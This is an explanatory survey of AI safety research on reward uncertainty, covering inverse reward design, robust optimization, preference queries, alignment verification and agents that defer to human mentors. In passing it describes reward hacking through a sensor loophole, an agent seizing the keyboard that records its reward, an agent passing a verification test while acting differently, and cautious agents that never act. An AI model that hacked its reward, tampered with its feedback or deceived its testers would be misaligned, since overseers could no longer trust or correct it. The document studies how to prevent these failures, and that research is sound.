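*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this kind of caution to a central problem in AI safety. In its example, an engineer writes a reward function for a robot that she expects to encounter grass, dirt and its target. After deployment, the robot encounters lava, which she never considered. If it follows her reward function literally, it may drive straight through the lava.

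Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat the written reward as evidence about the true one, just as other methods treat comparisons or demonstrations. They assume that Alice tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment she has in mind. If w is the true reward function and w̃ the written one, then

P(w̃ given w) is proportional to exp(β × value under w of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training)

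where β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over the true reward function. The training environment contains no lava, so any reward for lava would have led to the same behaviour there. The posterior therefore narrows the trade-off between grass and distance but leaves the reward for lava as uncertain as before.

To choose a route, the robot samples reward functions from the posterior and applies maximin, which selects the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. Some of the sampled functions penalize lava heavily, so a detour has the better worst case. Worst-case scoring with a reward ensemble applies the same rule to a handful of neural networks.

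The experiments used a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps. In the easier version, the robot could recognise each kind of terrain. In the harder one, it received 50 numbers for each square, and Alice had never built a lava detector. The cautious robot avoided lava much more reliably than a robot that followed the written reward literally. Both robots did worse when the written reward relied on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

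Another test concerned reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole in its reward function. Two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training, but in the test lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. The literal robot went to the lava. The posterior gave similar weight to reward functions based on either sensor, so the cautious robot went to a square that both sensors read as the target.

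Taking the minimum over the sampled functions separately at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole route. Regan and Boutilier had rejected the step-by-step approach for minimax regret because an adversary that can change the objective at every step is too powerful. With a limited sample, however, a minimum over the whole route is reliable only if a single sampled function penalises every dangerous terrain.

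The choice of zero point also matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that maximin selects an action with value 0 under every objective unless another action has a positive value under all the sampled functions. They tried setting zero at the starting state, at the mix of terrain on the robot's training route, and at a kind of average over all possible routes. The training mix worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps.

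These simulations were small. The method required every reward function to be a weighted sum of features, and it had to solve planning problems during inference, which was too slow for complex environments. The decision rule is also limited because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the main remedy to be asking the designer follow-up questions.

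### Does caution end in doing nothing?

The main objection to cautious rules is that the agent may never act, because with a wide enough set of objectives, nearly every action looks terrible under at least one of them. The pot of gold is a mild case of this problem. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, give the example of an autonomous car that never merges onto a busy highway.

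Inaction is unavoidable if the set contains both an objective and its negation, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed human behaviour alone cannot distinguish. Any action that is better than waiting under one is worse under the other by the same amount. Unanimity therefore rules out every such action, and so does maximin with waiting as the reference. If the only options are to act or to wait, both have the same largest regret, so minimax regret cannot decide between them. Before the agent can act, its designers have to exclude one of the two objectives by assumption.

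A single extreme objective can also determine the maximin choice. For example, an objective that values every garden option below −100 would do so even though no option does well under it. Puppe and Schlag (2006) describe the objection that maximin depends only on the state with the lowest payoffs, however low. They show that Milnor's axioms allow only maximin if the payoffs in different states overlap. If the payoffs in some states are always lower than in all others, the axioms also allow a rule that ignores those states.

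Minimax regret partly answers the objection, because it counts missed gains as well as damage. Under this rule, the agent in the garden takes C instead of waiting. But C could turn out 1 worse than waiting, so this reply will not satisfy anyone who wants a guarantee against harm.

Tail risk offers a more adjustable compromise. Brown and colleagues start from a posterior over reward functions, and their method, BROIL, chooses the policy that maximises

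w × (average value) + (1 − w) × (average value over the worst share α)

The agent ignores risk when w = 1 and considers only the worst cases when w = 0. In the garden, with α at 10 per cent, the robot waits if w is below 0.41, takes C if w is between 0.41 and 0.93, and takes B if w is higher. The designers still have to choose w and α, but they can see how much each setting lowers the average value.

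A linear program can find the best policy, because the average over the worst cases equals

max over σ of [ σ − (1/α) × average of max(σ − V_θ(π), 0) ]

The best σ is the value at which the worst share begins. A solver can choose σ and the policy's visitation frequencies together. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states this way in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. They note that optimising a percentile directly is NP-hard.

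BROIL can also measure a policy's value relative to a demonstrator's. In one test, the demonstrator crossed white squares and avoided red ones, which left the penalty for red uncertain. With absolute value, the most cautious policy took a shortcut through a red square, because white squares probably carried a penalty too and the shortcut crossed fewer of them. With relative value, the most cautious policy avoided red completely, because entering a red square risked a penalty that the demonstrator had avoided.

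With the demonstrator's behavior as a baseline, a cautious agent can do something more useful than stand still. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) points out that the agent can imitate the demonstrator where it is uncertain whether a state is good, while visiting states it is confident are good more often than the demonstrator did and those it is confident are bad less often.

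Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use a baseline with a proxy, a written reward that is only correlated with the true one. They assume that the correlation is r in the situations that a trusted reference policy visits. The agent then applies maximin to every reward function with this correlation. For any policy that stays within those situations, they prove that

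improvement over the reference ≥ r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

The improvement is measured in standard deviations of the true reward under the reference policy. P is the policy's gain in proxy reward, also in standard deviations, and χ² measures how far its behaviour departs from the reference. Suppose r is 0.6 and P is 1. If χ² is 1.25, the policy improves on the reference by at least 0.2. If χ² is 2, the bound falls to −0.2, and keeping the reference policy gives a better guarantee. The penalty disappears when r is 1. The agent follows the reference when r is 0.

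Liu and colleagues tested the method in five simulated environments, including traffic control, pandemic policy and language model training. It had better worst-case results than an earlier method that also penalises departures from the reference, and it remained competitive on the true reward. Caution therefore did little harm to performance in these tests, where a usable reference policy was available. The result also depends on r, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

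They also addressed excessive caution by shrinking the set to weighted sums of known features. This version did best when the worst-case reward used the same features as the proxy. Its performance declined when the evaluation used features missing in training, while the policy trained on the wider set lost very little. Narrowing the set makes an agent less cautious but risks excluding the true objective.

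### When waiting does harm

The objection and many of the replies treat waiting as safe. In the garden example, waiting is worth 0 under every objective only because the designers assumed that a waiting robot does no damage. If the robot crushes 1 unit of lawn where it stands, waiting is worth −λ. Route C causes the same damage but saves 4 units of time, so it is better than waiting under every objective, and even maximin now selects route C.

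Brown and colleagues give a more realistic example, a factory machine with expensive parts. Not replacing the parts as the machine ages is cheap on average but occasionally very costly. They drew 2,000 possible reward functions and computed policies with α at 1 per cent. The risk-neutral policy never replaced any parts. The most risk-averse one always replaced them in the last of four stages of ageing, and sometimes in the two stages before it.

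Designers should also distinguish an agent that stops from one that was never deployed. Marklund and colleagues' baseline includes whatever people would do without the agent. If a self-driving car stops in the middle of a motorway, its passengers are worse off than if they had driven themselves. An agent that has already started a task therefore needs a fallback that is safe from its current state, which could be handing the decision to a trusted human.

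## Which question should the agent ask next?

A cautious decision rule limits the harm the garden robot can do while λ could be anywhere between 0.75 and 5. If the person comes back and is willing to answer a question or two, the robot can also narrow the range. It has six pairs of options to ask about, and some are much more useful than others.

No yes-or-no question is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining candidates. Finding the right one among N candidates therefore takes at least log₂ N questions in the worst case, or 20 for a million numbers in Ulam's game without lies. A program reaches this minimum only if it can always find a question that splits the candidates evenly. If every question splits them 90 to 10 and the right candidate is always in the larger part, a million candidates take about 130 questions.

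### Removing as much of the set as possible

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a rule called volume removal. The program shows a person the pair of trajectories whose comparison would, in expectation, eliminate the largest part of the hypothesis space. It computes new trajectories for each question instead of choosing from a fixed list, which gives it more chances to split the space evenly. In a simulated driving task, the method learned the objective faster than versions that did not select their questions or did not compute new trajectories.

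The disagreement score in Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting applies the same principle to a small sample of networks. But questions chosen because a few networks disagreed on them have sometimes done worse than random ones.

### Questions that people can answer

A question that splits the possibilities evenly can still be a bad one. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) describes a household robot that has to learn how fast a person would like it to reach for a plate. Any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the preferred one, so the robot splits the range in half by asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. Nobody can see the difference between those speeds, so the answer will be close to random.

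Bıyık and colleagues also found a flaw in the volume removal formula. To allow for mistaken answers, the program multiplies each objective's weight by the probability of the answer under that objective, and it scores the question by the average weight it expects to remove. With two options, the highest possible score is one half. A question that splits the set evenly and that everyone can answer with confidence reaches this score, but so does a question that shows the same trajectory twice. Either answer then halves every objective's weight, so the relative weights stay the same and the robot learns nothing. They conclude that volume removal works in practice only because the optimiser usually gets stuck on some other question before it finds this one.

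They propose choosing the question with the highest information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − average over θ of H(answer given θ)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's objective, which is high when the options are nearly equal under that objective. A question comparing two identical trajectories scores 1 − 1 = 0. A question scores 1 − 0 = 1 if the robot considers both answers equally likely but knowing the objective would make the answer certain.

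In four simulated tasks, choosing questions by information gain made it possible to learn the objective from fewer questions than choosing them by volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues then tested both methods with 15 people in two simulations and 12 people with a real robot arm. Participants answered 15 questions from each method, in random order. They rated the information gain questions as easier in all three settings, and in the simulations they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions.

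Another remedy is to let people answer "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues model this with a parameter δ for the smallest difference a person can perceive. With δ = 1, the value in their simulations, someone comparing two equally good options gives this answer 46 per cent of the time. Allowing "about equal" reduced wrong answers for both methods.

### Learning the objective or settling the action

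*A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) points out that both criteria reduce uncertainty about the parameters of the reward function. The garden robot, however, needs to know which route to take, not the value of λ. The table compares three questions, assuming that all values of λ between 0.75 and 5 are equally likely. The information gain is calculated assuming that answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and the other columns are calculated assuming that each answer is true.

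| Question | Tie at λ = | Split of the range (%) | Information gain | Largest regret left, by answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or D? | 1.67 | 22 / 78 | 0.57 bits | A: 0, D: 1.33 |
| B or C? | 3 | 53 / 47 | 0.20 bits | B: 0, C: 1 |
| B or D? | 3.5 | 65 / 35 | 0.43 bits | B: 0.5, D: 0.5 |

To halve the range of λ, the robot should ask "B or C?" If the person says B, B is best for every remaining λ, and the robot can stop asking. If the person says C, λ lies between 3 and 5, and the robot can take C with a regret of at most 1.

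Information gain is highest for "A or D?", because those two options differ so much in value for most λ that the person will rarely answer wrongly. But if the person answers D, which is more likely, the robot's regret could still be up to 1.33. For the best guarantee after a single question, the robot should ask "B or D?" and choose whichever option the person picks, which keeps its regret to at most 0.5.

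Regan and Boutilier measured how much this distinction matters in larger problems. In their experiment, the reward for each combination of state and action is unknown but has a lower and an upper bound. The program picks one reward and asks whether it is at least the midpoint between its bounds, so either answer halves the interval. A designer can rephrase this as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, which people find easier than judging a number.

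Regan and Boutilier compared two ways to choose which reward to ask about. The first always chooses the reward with the widest interval. Each reward belongs to an action in a state, and the second method weights the width of its interval by how often the current minimax regret policy, or the rival policy that gives it the most regret, takes that action in that state. The second method skips rewards that affect neither policy, because asking about them cannot reduce the regret between the two.

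They tested both methods on 20 random problems, each with ten states and five actions, and so 50 unknown rewards. The regret-driven questions reduced the largest regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions on average, or less than two per reward. At that point the program's policy was provably optimal, although 67.8 per cent of the original uncertainty, measured as the total width of the intervals, remained. Halving the widest interval left only 15.6 per cent of the uncertainty but reduced regret more slowly. The regret-driven program never asked about most of the rewards and asked up to eight questions about a few important ones.

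The policy was nearly optimal after fewer than 50 questions, so much of the questioning only proved that it was good. Regan and Boutilier also paired both ways of choosing questions with maximin policies. After the first few questions, the regret-driven program had a better worst-case value than either maximin version, even though maximin optimises worst-case value. The regret-driven program did better because its questions had removed more of the uncertainty that mattered.

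A second test was to divide computing resources between two servers as demand changed. With 90 states and ten actions, this problem has 900 unknown rewards. No person has to answer the questions, but finding the value of one allocation can take a long simulation. The regret-driven program brought regret almost to zero after 200 questions and queried only 12 per cent of the rewards. The corresponding maximin program queried about 68 per cent.

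This is strong evidence that an agent can act well while most of its objective remains unknown. But the simulated answers contained no mistakes, and Regan and Boutilier did not compare their method with information gain. They also warn that people may confuse a step's reward with its long-term value, since a step can look good merely because it leads to a good state.

### Questions that prepare for new tasks

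An agent can safely leave most of the objective unknown only while its task stays the same. If the person prefers B to C, the robot can stop asking about the four options. But if the route that saves 12 and causes 4 units of damage opens, the robot has to ask again, because that route beats B under some of the remaining objectives but not others. An agent that will face many new situations therefore has reason to learn more than its current task requires.

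*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) extends Inverse Reward Design, which treats a written reward function as evidence about the true one. In the paper's example, Alice writes a reward function for a program that buys her airline tickets. She penalises price and stopovers, and the program picks the right flight in the training examples. She forgets to penalise overnight flights because no training example makes the program choose one wrongly. Like an optimal demonstration, the final reward function therefore does not show how Alice ranks the other flights.

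In the active version, Alice chooses between reward functions that lead to different suboptimal flights. In one question, neither function penalises stopovers. One selects an $8 daytime flight and the other a $6 overnight flight. Alice picks the first, and the program infers that she dislikes overnight flights. The program chooses each set of reward functions for its information gain. In another format, the program fixes most of the weights and Alice sets the rest, for example by moving a slider and watching how the behaviour changes.

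Mindermann and colleagues tested this on flight shopping and on navigation in a small grid, with a million candidate objectives and 20 questions per run. A question with five options can provide up to 2.3 bits, so nine questions could in principle identify one of the million candidates. The selected questions led to much lower regret in new environments than random questions or the original method, and often recovered the true objective completely.

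Other experiments used true objectives that depended on products of features, while the program still asked only about simple weighted sums. The program could infer these objectives if its hypothesis space included them. If the hypothesis space contained only weighted sums, the program's uncertainty became low but its regret in new environments was still high. Low uncertainty is therefore weak evidence that the questions have worked when the hypothesis space may be wrong.

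Questions about a single training environment cannot reveal the value of something that never appears there, such as lava. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, therefore groups the environments an agent encounters during deployment into batches. The program selects one question for the whole batch, and the person answers it separately for each environment. Meanwhile, the agent plans cautiously, for example by taking the average reward across sampled objectives and subtracting the variance.

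In simulations, the single-environment method came close to optimal performance after about 50 answers but never fully identified the objective. The batch method fully identified it after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the size and number of the batches, or after about 40 when every batch introduced new features. This fits the earlier result that a second environment can reveal differences that don't appear in the first.

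The method saves the person less effort than the number of questions suggests, because one question covering ten environments requires ten answers. Liampas tried using a single answer for the whole batch, but the probabilities never settled on one objective, because a reward function may do best in one environment and worst in another. The cautious planner also gave up a lot of reward early on, sometimes staying near its starting point. Worse, Liampas points out, an agent with a large enough penalty on variance could choose a harmful action merely because it is certain of the result.

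Simulated people gave all the answers in both sets of experiments. Real designers may find it hard to predict what behaviour a reward function will produce, so the programs would need to show it to them.

### Asking permission for side effects

An agent can also ask what it may change, instead of how much things are worth. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, consider a robot that has to turn off a switch. The shortest route dirties a carpet, and others require opening a door or moving boxes that may contain something fragile. The robot knows it may change some features of its surroundings and must not change others. It treats any feature it is unsure about as forbidden until the person gives permission.

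Most features are not worth asking about, so the robot first finds the ones that the best plan would change under at least one possible set of answers. In the example, this rules out one door and one box that no good plan would touch. If the robot can ask about only k of the remaining features, it calculates, for each set of k, the most it could lose by asking about that set instead of a different one. It then asks about the set with the smallest worst-case loss.

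Suppose a route that changes nothing takes 20 minutes. Crossing the carpet takes 10, going through the door takes 16, and going through the door and moving a box takes 12. If the robot can ask about only two features, it should ask about the carpet and the door. In the worst case, the carpet is off limits but the door and the box are not, so the robot takes 16 minutes when it could have taken 12. If it asked about the door and the box instead, it could miss the carpet route and lose up to 10 minutes.

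Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials in a small grid with ten carpets. Their algorithm always found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, and it took far less time once k grew. It also beat a greedy method that adds features one at a time, most clearly when the robot could ask about four out of ten relevant features. The greedy method did about as well when k was very small or close to the number of relevant features.

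The program can safely use approximations to choose its question, because a badly chosen question wastes the person's time but does not give the robot permission to do anything. The safety guarantee still depends on a list of features that includes everything the person cares about, and on the robot correctly predicting what its actions will change.

### Choosing the kind of feedback

A robot can also choose which kind of feedback to ask for. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes what each kind contributes. A demonstration outlines a task, a correction refines one part of a movement, and a comparison ranks complete attempts.

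*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) presents a program that chooses which states to ask about and which feedback format to use. It groups similar states and samples more from groups where recent feedback contradicted its predictions. It then chooses a format based on how much it has learned from each one so far, how much effort each takes, and how likely the person is to respond, with a bonus for formats it has rarely tried. The formats include approving an action, correcting it, ranking two actions, and demonstrating a safe one. The program can also use the direction of a person's gaze.

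In four simulated tasks, the program caused about as much unwanted damage as the best alternative, or less. Corrections were the most effective single format, but a person has to watch the robot the whole time to give them. Demonstrations worked better before corrections when a robot had to push a box past hazards, but after them when it had to avoid breaking vases. A designer could hardly predict which order would work better, which is a good reason to let the program adapt. The experiments assumed that feedback was always accurate and that the program knew how much effort each format took and how likely the person was to provide it. Anand and Saisubramanian had not yet tested the method in a user study.

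### Testing an agent that has already learned

Checking whether an agent has a suitable objective can take fewer questions than teaching it one. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) compares this check to a driving test. The agent answers questions from a person who knows what they want, and it passes if every policy that is optimal under its own objective is also optimal under the person's.

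Suppose the person's λ is 2, so B is the right route in the garden. A robot that prefers B to A must have a λ above 0.75, and one that prefers B to C must have a λ below 3. Every robot that gives both answers will take B, so these two questions are enough, even though the tester never learns the robot's exact λ. The question about B and D is redundant because it only shows that λ is below 3.5.

The general method works the same way when both objectives are weighted sums of the same features. Comparing a best action with a worse one gives an inequality that the agent's weights must satisfy. A linear program removes the redundant inequalities, and those that remain form the test. The inequalities must be strict because otherwise an agent whose objective is zero everywhere would pass.

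If people cannot write down their objective, the program can build an approximate test from their comparisons. In a driving simulation, one such test, cut from 100 simulated comparisons to six questions, classified every candidate objective correctly. When real people supplied the comparisons in a pilot study, accuracy fell to 72 per cent, which is too low to certify a car.

Brown and colleagues also prove that two questions can cover an infinite family of environments with the same states and rewards. Answering each question requires the agent's complete policy in a specially constructed environment, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest. All the exact tests assume that the agent acts rationally on the objective its answers reveal, so an agent that answers one way and acts another would also pass. Watching its actions in a few states does not solve this, because an agent with a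 partly random policy may act differently the next time.

### When to stop asking

Answering questions takes the person's time, so Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for each question from its information gain. They prove that the robot should stop as soon as no question's information gain exceeds its penalty. Information has diminishing returns, so if no single question is worth asking, no series of questions is either. The penalty can differ between questions. In one experiment, they made it smaller when the two trajectories differed mainly in one feature, because such comparisons may be easier to interpret.

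This rule chooses questions by how much they reveal about the objective, so it can keep the robot asking when the answers have no practical benefit. Suppose the garden robot already knows that λ is between 0.75 and 3. Asking "A or D?" would then provide 0.63 bits, more than it did at the start, but B is the best route whatever the answer. A designer would also have to decide how many bits justify taking a minute of the person's time.

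Regret gives a more natural stopping point, because the largest regret limits how much further answers could improve the result. The robot can stop when the effort of answering another question would outweigh that possible improvement. Regan and Boutilier suggest stopping once the largest regret reaches an acceptable level. They add that a program that halves the widest interval needs to calculate regret only for this check, and could save time by checking only after every few questions.

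However, a robot should not stop asking questions just because no single question would reduce its regret. Questions have diminishing returns in information, but not always in how much they improve the robot's actions. If the only quick route to the switch requires both opening a door and moving a box, the robot saves time only if it has permission for both.

False answers can also end the questioning too early. If λ is really 5, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 12 per cent chance that the person will wrongly say B when asked "B or C?". A robot that treats this answer as true will take B, worth −3, and ask nothing more. The chance of the same mistake falls to 5 per cent with "B or D?", because those two options differ more in value. An easy question that confirms the choice may therefore be worth asking even when the consistent set shows no regret.

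If the robot does not yet have a safe policy, it needs a different stopping rule. With the algorithm in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), the robot asks about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. If none exists, more questions about side effects cannot help, and the robot has to leave the task to a person.

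## When should the agent hand over to a human, and what can be proved about its safety?

A robot that lets a person make every decision is as safe as that person but saves no work, so a useful robot needs a rule for when to hand over. So far the garden robot has been unsure only about its objective and has known what each route would do. A real robot may be unsure about both its objective and the effects of its actions. For example, if it has never driven through the flower bed, it can't know what would happen there.

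### Planning for the worst of the likely worlds

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent whose hypotheses each cover both its surroundings and its objective. Each hypothesis is a world-model, which predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will receive after any sequence of actions. The agent gives every world-model a prior probability and updates it by Bayes' rule. It then keeps the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, and applies the maximin rule to these models.

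In this example, values lie between 0 and 1:

| World-model | Probability | Value of the usual path | Value of the flower bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

If β is 0.8, the robot keeps the first two models and drives through the flower bed, because doing so is worth at least 0.6 under both. If β is 0.9, it also keeps the third model and stays on the path. If β is 0.97, it keeps all four. Both options then have a worst-case value of 0, and the robot hands the decision to its mentor, a trusted human or policy.

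The agent also hands over when the mentor might do much better. At every step, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random according to their probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor acts. Suppose β is 0.9 and the robot draws world-model 1 and a mentor who would cross the flower bed. The mentor's value is 0.8 and the robot's is 0.4. If the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the robot hands over 20 per cent of the time. A pessimistic agent avoids exploring, so without the mentor it might never find out that the flower bed is fine.

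The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. If β is close enough to 1, then with a probability as high as the designers choose, either the mentor will be the first to cause such an event or it will never happen. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it, but a program within the computing limits of the world-models must be able to recognise it. It follows that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes an action that the mentor would never take.

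The proof constructs a second world-model that makes the same predictions as the true one until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before the event can distinguish the two models, so their relative probability stays the same until then. If β is high enough, the second model stays in the set and any action that causes the event has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent will choose another action or hand over to a human.

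The probability that this protection fails is at most

(1 − β) / (prior probability of the twin)

If the twin's prior is one in a million and the designers tolerate a 1 per cent chance of failure, β must be at least 0.99999999. Letting the mentor make all the decisions for a long initial period can help, because it raises the probability of the true world-model and its twin together.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of handing over tends to zero. The agent may even do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, and the agent learns to pick the better one more than half the time. They argue only informally that the agent may also do better in complex environments, because a 99 per cent pessimistic agent can exploit any pattern that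 its observations make 99 per cent certain, and they think people very often miss such patterns.

They also give an informal argument about reward tampering, in which an agent takes control of whatever records its reward. Suppose an operator types the rewards on a keyboard. The reward might be the operator's satisfaction in one world-model and the number typed in another. An ordinary learner could benefit from seizing the keyboard to see which model is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models would not, because seizing the keyboard earns little if the reward is the operator's satisfaction.

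### An imagined loss

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar result from an agent that maximises expected value. Averaging over objectives made the garden robot ignore how much they disagreed, but this agent is more cautious because its prior includes a terrible reward of −L, for some large L, even though true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Long experience of normal rewards makes −L seem unlikely in familiar situations. In a new situation the agent cannot rule it out, and it has little to gain because no reward exceeds 1.

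If p is the probability of receiving −L from now on, the value of the agent's best policy is at most

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p

A mentor takes over whenever the predicted value is −1 or less. With L = 999, a 0.2 per cent chance of permanent loss is enough to trigger this. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them.

The safety theorem again covers events without precedent. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event. There is a fixed constant C such that if

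L ≥ 2^(K + C)

the agent's own policy never triggers the event before a mentor does. Each extra bit in the event's description doubles the loss that the designers have to build in. A single lapse by a mentor doesn't end the protection if L is larger still, because the agent's policy can cause the n-th occurrence only if n × log²(n + 1) exceeds L / 2^(K + C).

The capability theorem compares the agent with its best mentor. Over T steps, the number of steps at which the agent is noticeably worse than that mentor grows at a rate close to T^(2/3), so it becomes a vanishing share of the total. The expected number of safety takeovers over the agent's whole life is at most

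L / (1 − γ) × ln(1 / prior probability of the true world)

where γ is the discount factor. With L = 999, γ = 0.9 and a prior of one in a million, this is about 138,000 steps. The random takeovers last longer. On the schedule that Ebtekar and Cohen analyse, with the same γ, they take up about 19 per cent of the agent's time around the millionth step and 3 per cent around the billionth.

These theorems improve on the 2020 results. The older agent had only one mentor, and the proof that it would match the mentor did not show how long this would take. Its safety bound was weaker the more complicated the true world was, while the new bound depends only on the event and holds with certainty. The new rule for safety takeovers is also simpler, since it compares one number with a fixed threshold.

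The new agent's main drawback is that no computer can run it exactly, because its prior includes every computable world. The 2020 agent can limit itself to world-models that run quickly, although it would still be very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen also point out that their agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. It may never try to achieve a result that requires more skill than any mentor has, because doing so would be unprecedented. More adventurous mentors could help if someone can verify that they are safe.

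### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

An agent can also do without a prior over worlds. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that meets a new situation at each of T steps and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The agent never observes these probabilities, but it aims to maximise their product, which is its chance of getting through all T steps. Most learning theory requires only that the average loss per step shrink, which is not enough here because a risk of 0.1 per cent at each of 1,000 steps leaves only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe.

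They assume that the mentor's advice carries over to similar situations, so that copying an action the mentor took in a nearby situation adds risk at most proportional to the distance between the two. Even so, their general result is negative. If the share of steps at which an agent asks for help tends to zero, there are environments in which the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

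The proof uses situations that lie on a line from 0 to 1. Suppose the line has 10,000 sections, and in each section a coin toss has determined which of two actions is safe. The agent can't use advice about one section to learn about the others. Each wrong action has a 0.0025 per cent chance, on average, of causing a catastrophe. If the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps, it has no advice about at least 9,000 sections. It will make about 450,000 wrong guesses and have roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

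Asking can become rare if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that the agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. One standard condition for such learning is that the class has finite VC dimension, the measure of flexibility used for batch cutting, and that situations are not too concentrated in one small region. The coin tosses violate this condition because they allow any pattern of safe actions across the sections, whose number grows with T.

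The algorithm keeps a weight for every candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. It usually follows a policy drawn according to these weights. It asks for help at random times, and also whenever the mentor has never taken the proposed action in a similar situation. Mistakes are rare, and those that remain carry little risk because they happen in familiar situations. As T grows, the agent's total chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help tends to zero.

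This analysis judges the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations, so it does not count the harm an agent does by getting itself into worse situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to environments where actions have lasting effects. In the paper's example, one action leads to Heaven, where rewards are high forever, and the other leads to Hell, where they are low forever. An agent that cannot ask for help cannot tell which is which. Some earlier guarantees compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current state. An agent in Hell meets that standard because nothing it does there can change its rewards.

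Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and makes every decision. They prove that the agent's average shortfall in reward and the share of steps on which it asks the mentor a question both tend to zero. This holds even if there are infinitely many states, nobody ever resets the agent, and the agent never observes its rewards. The central step of the proof shows that an algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in general will also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor.

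However, the agent's questions become rare very slowly. If n numbers describe each state, the bound on the number of questions over T steps grows as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)). With ten numbers and a million steps, that is about 530,000 questions, ignoring constant factors. The agent must also measure perfectly how far a new state is from the ones it knows, and detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is an open problem. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest giving the agent some data at the start so that it asks fewer questions.

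### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a filter that could be added to an existing agent as a safeguard. The filter checks each proposed action and blocks it if the probability of harm might be too high. That probability depends on which theory of the world is true. Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority, so the filter follows the member most worried about harm.

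Real theories are not equally plausible, so the filter needs a cut-off. It keeps every theory whose posterior probability is above α, and some less likely ones too, because it measures each theory only against those that are likelier. If

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is in the set at every step, and the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest estimate in the set.

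The true theory generates the data, so its posterior is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share whose price is 1 divided by the true theory's posterior. This price does not rise on average, so it has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever rising twentyfold. Otherwise, an investor could make a profit on average by buying the share and selling it after that rise. A true theory with a prior of 0.01 therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of its posterior ever falling below 0.0005. With this prior, a guarantee with δ = 0.05 requires α to be below 0.0005.

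Such a low cut-off makes the filter very cautious. Up to 2,000 theories can each have a posterior of 0.0005, and any of them can block an action. If a theory with a probability of 0.1 per cent predicts serious harm, the filter blocks the action even if all the other theories predict no harm. Designers also don't know the true theory's prior, so they have to assume a low one. If they assume one in a million, α must be below 0.00000005, and 20 million theories could then each be probable enough to block an action. More data may not help, because some simple theories fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. The twin world-models in Cohen and Hutter's proof have the same property, which makes that agent safe.

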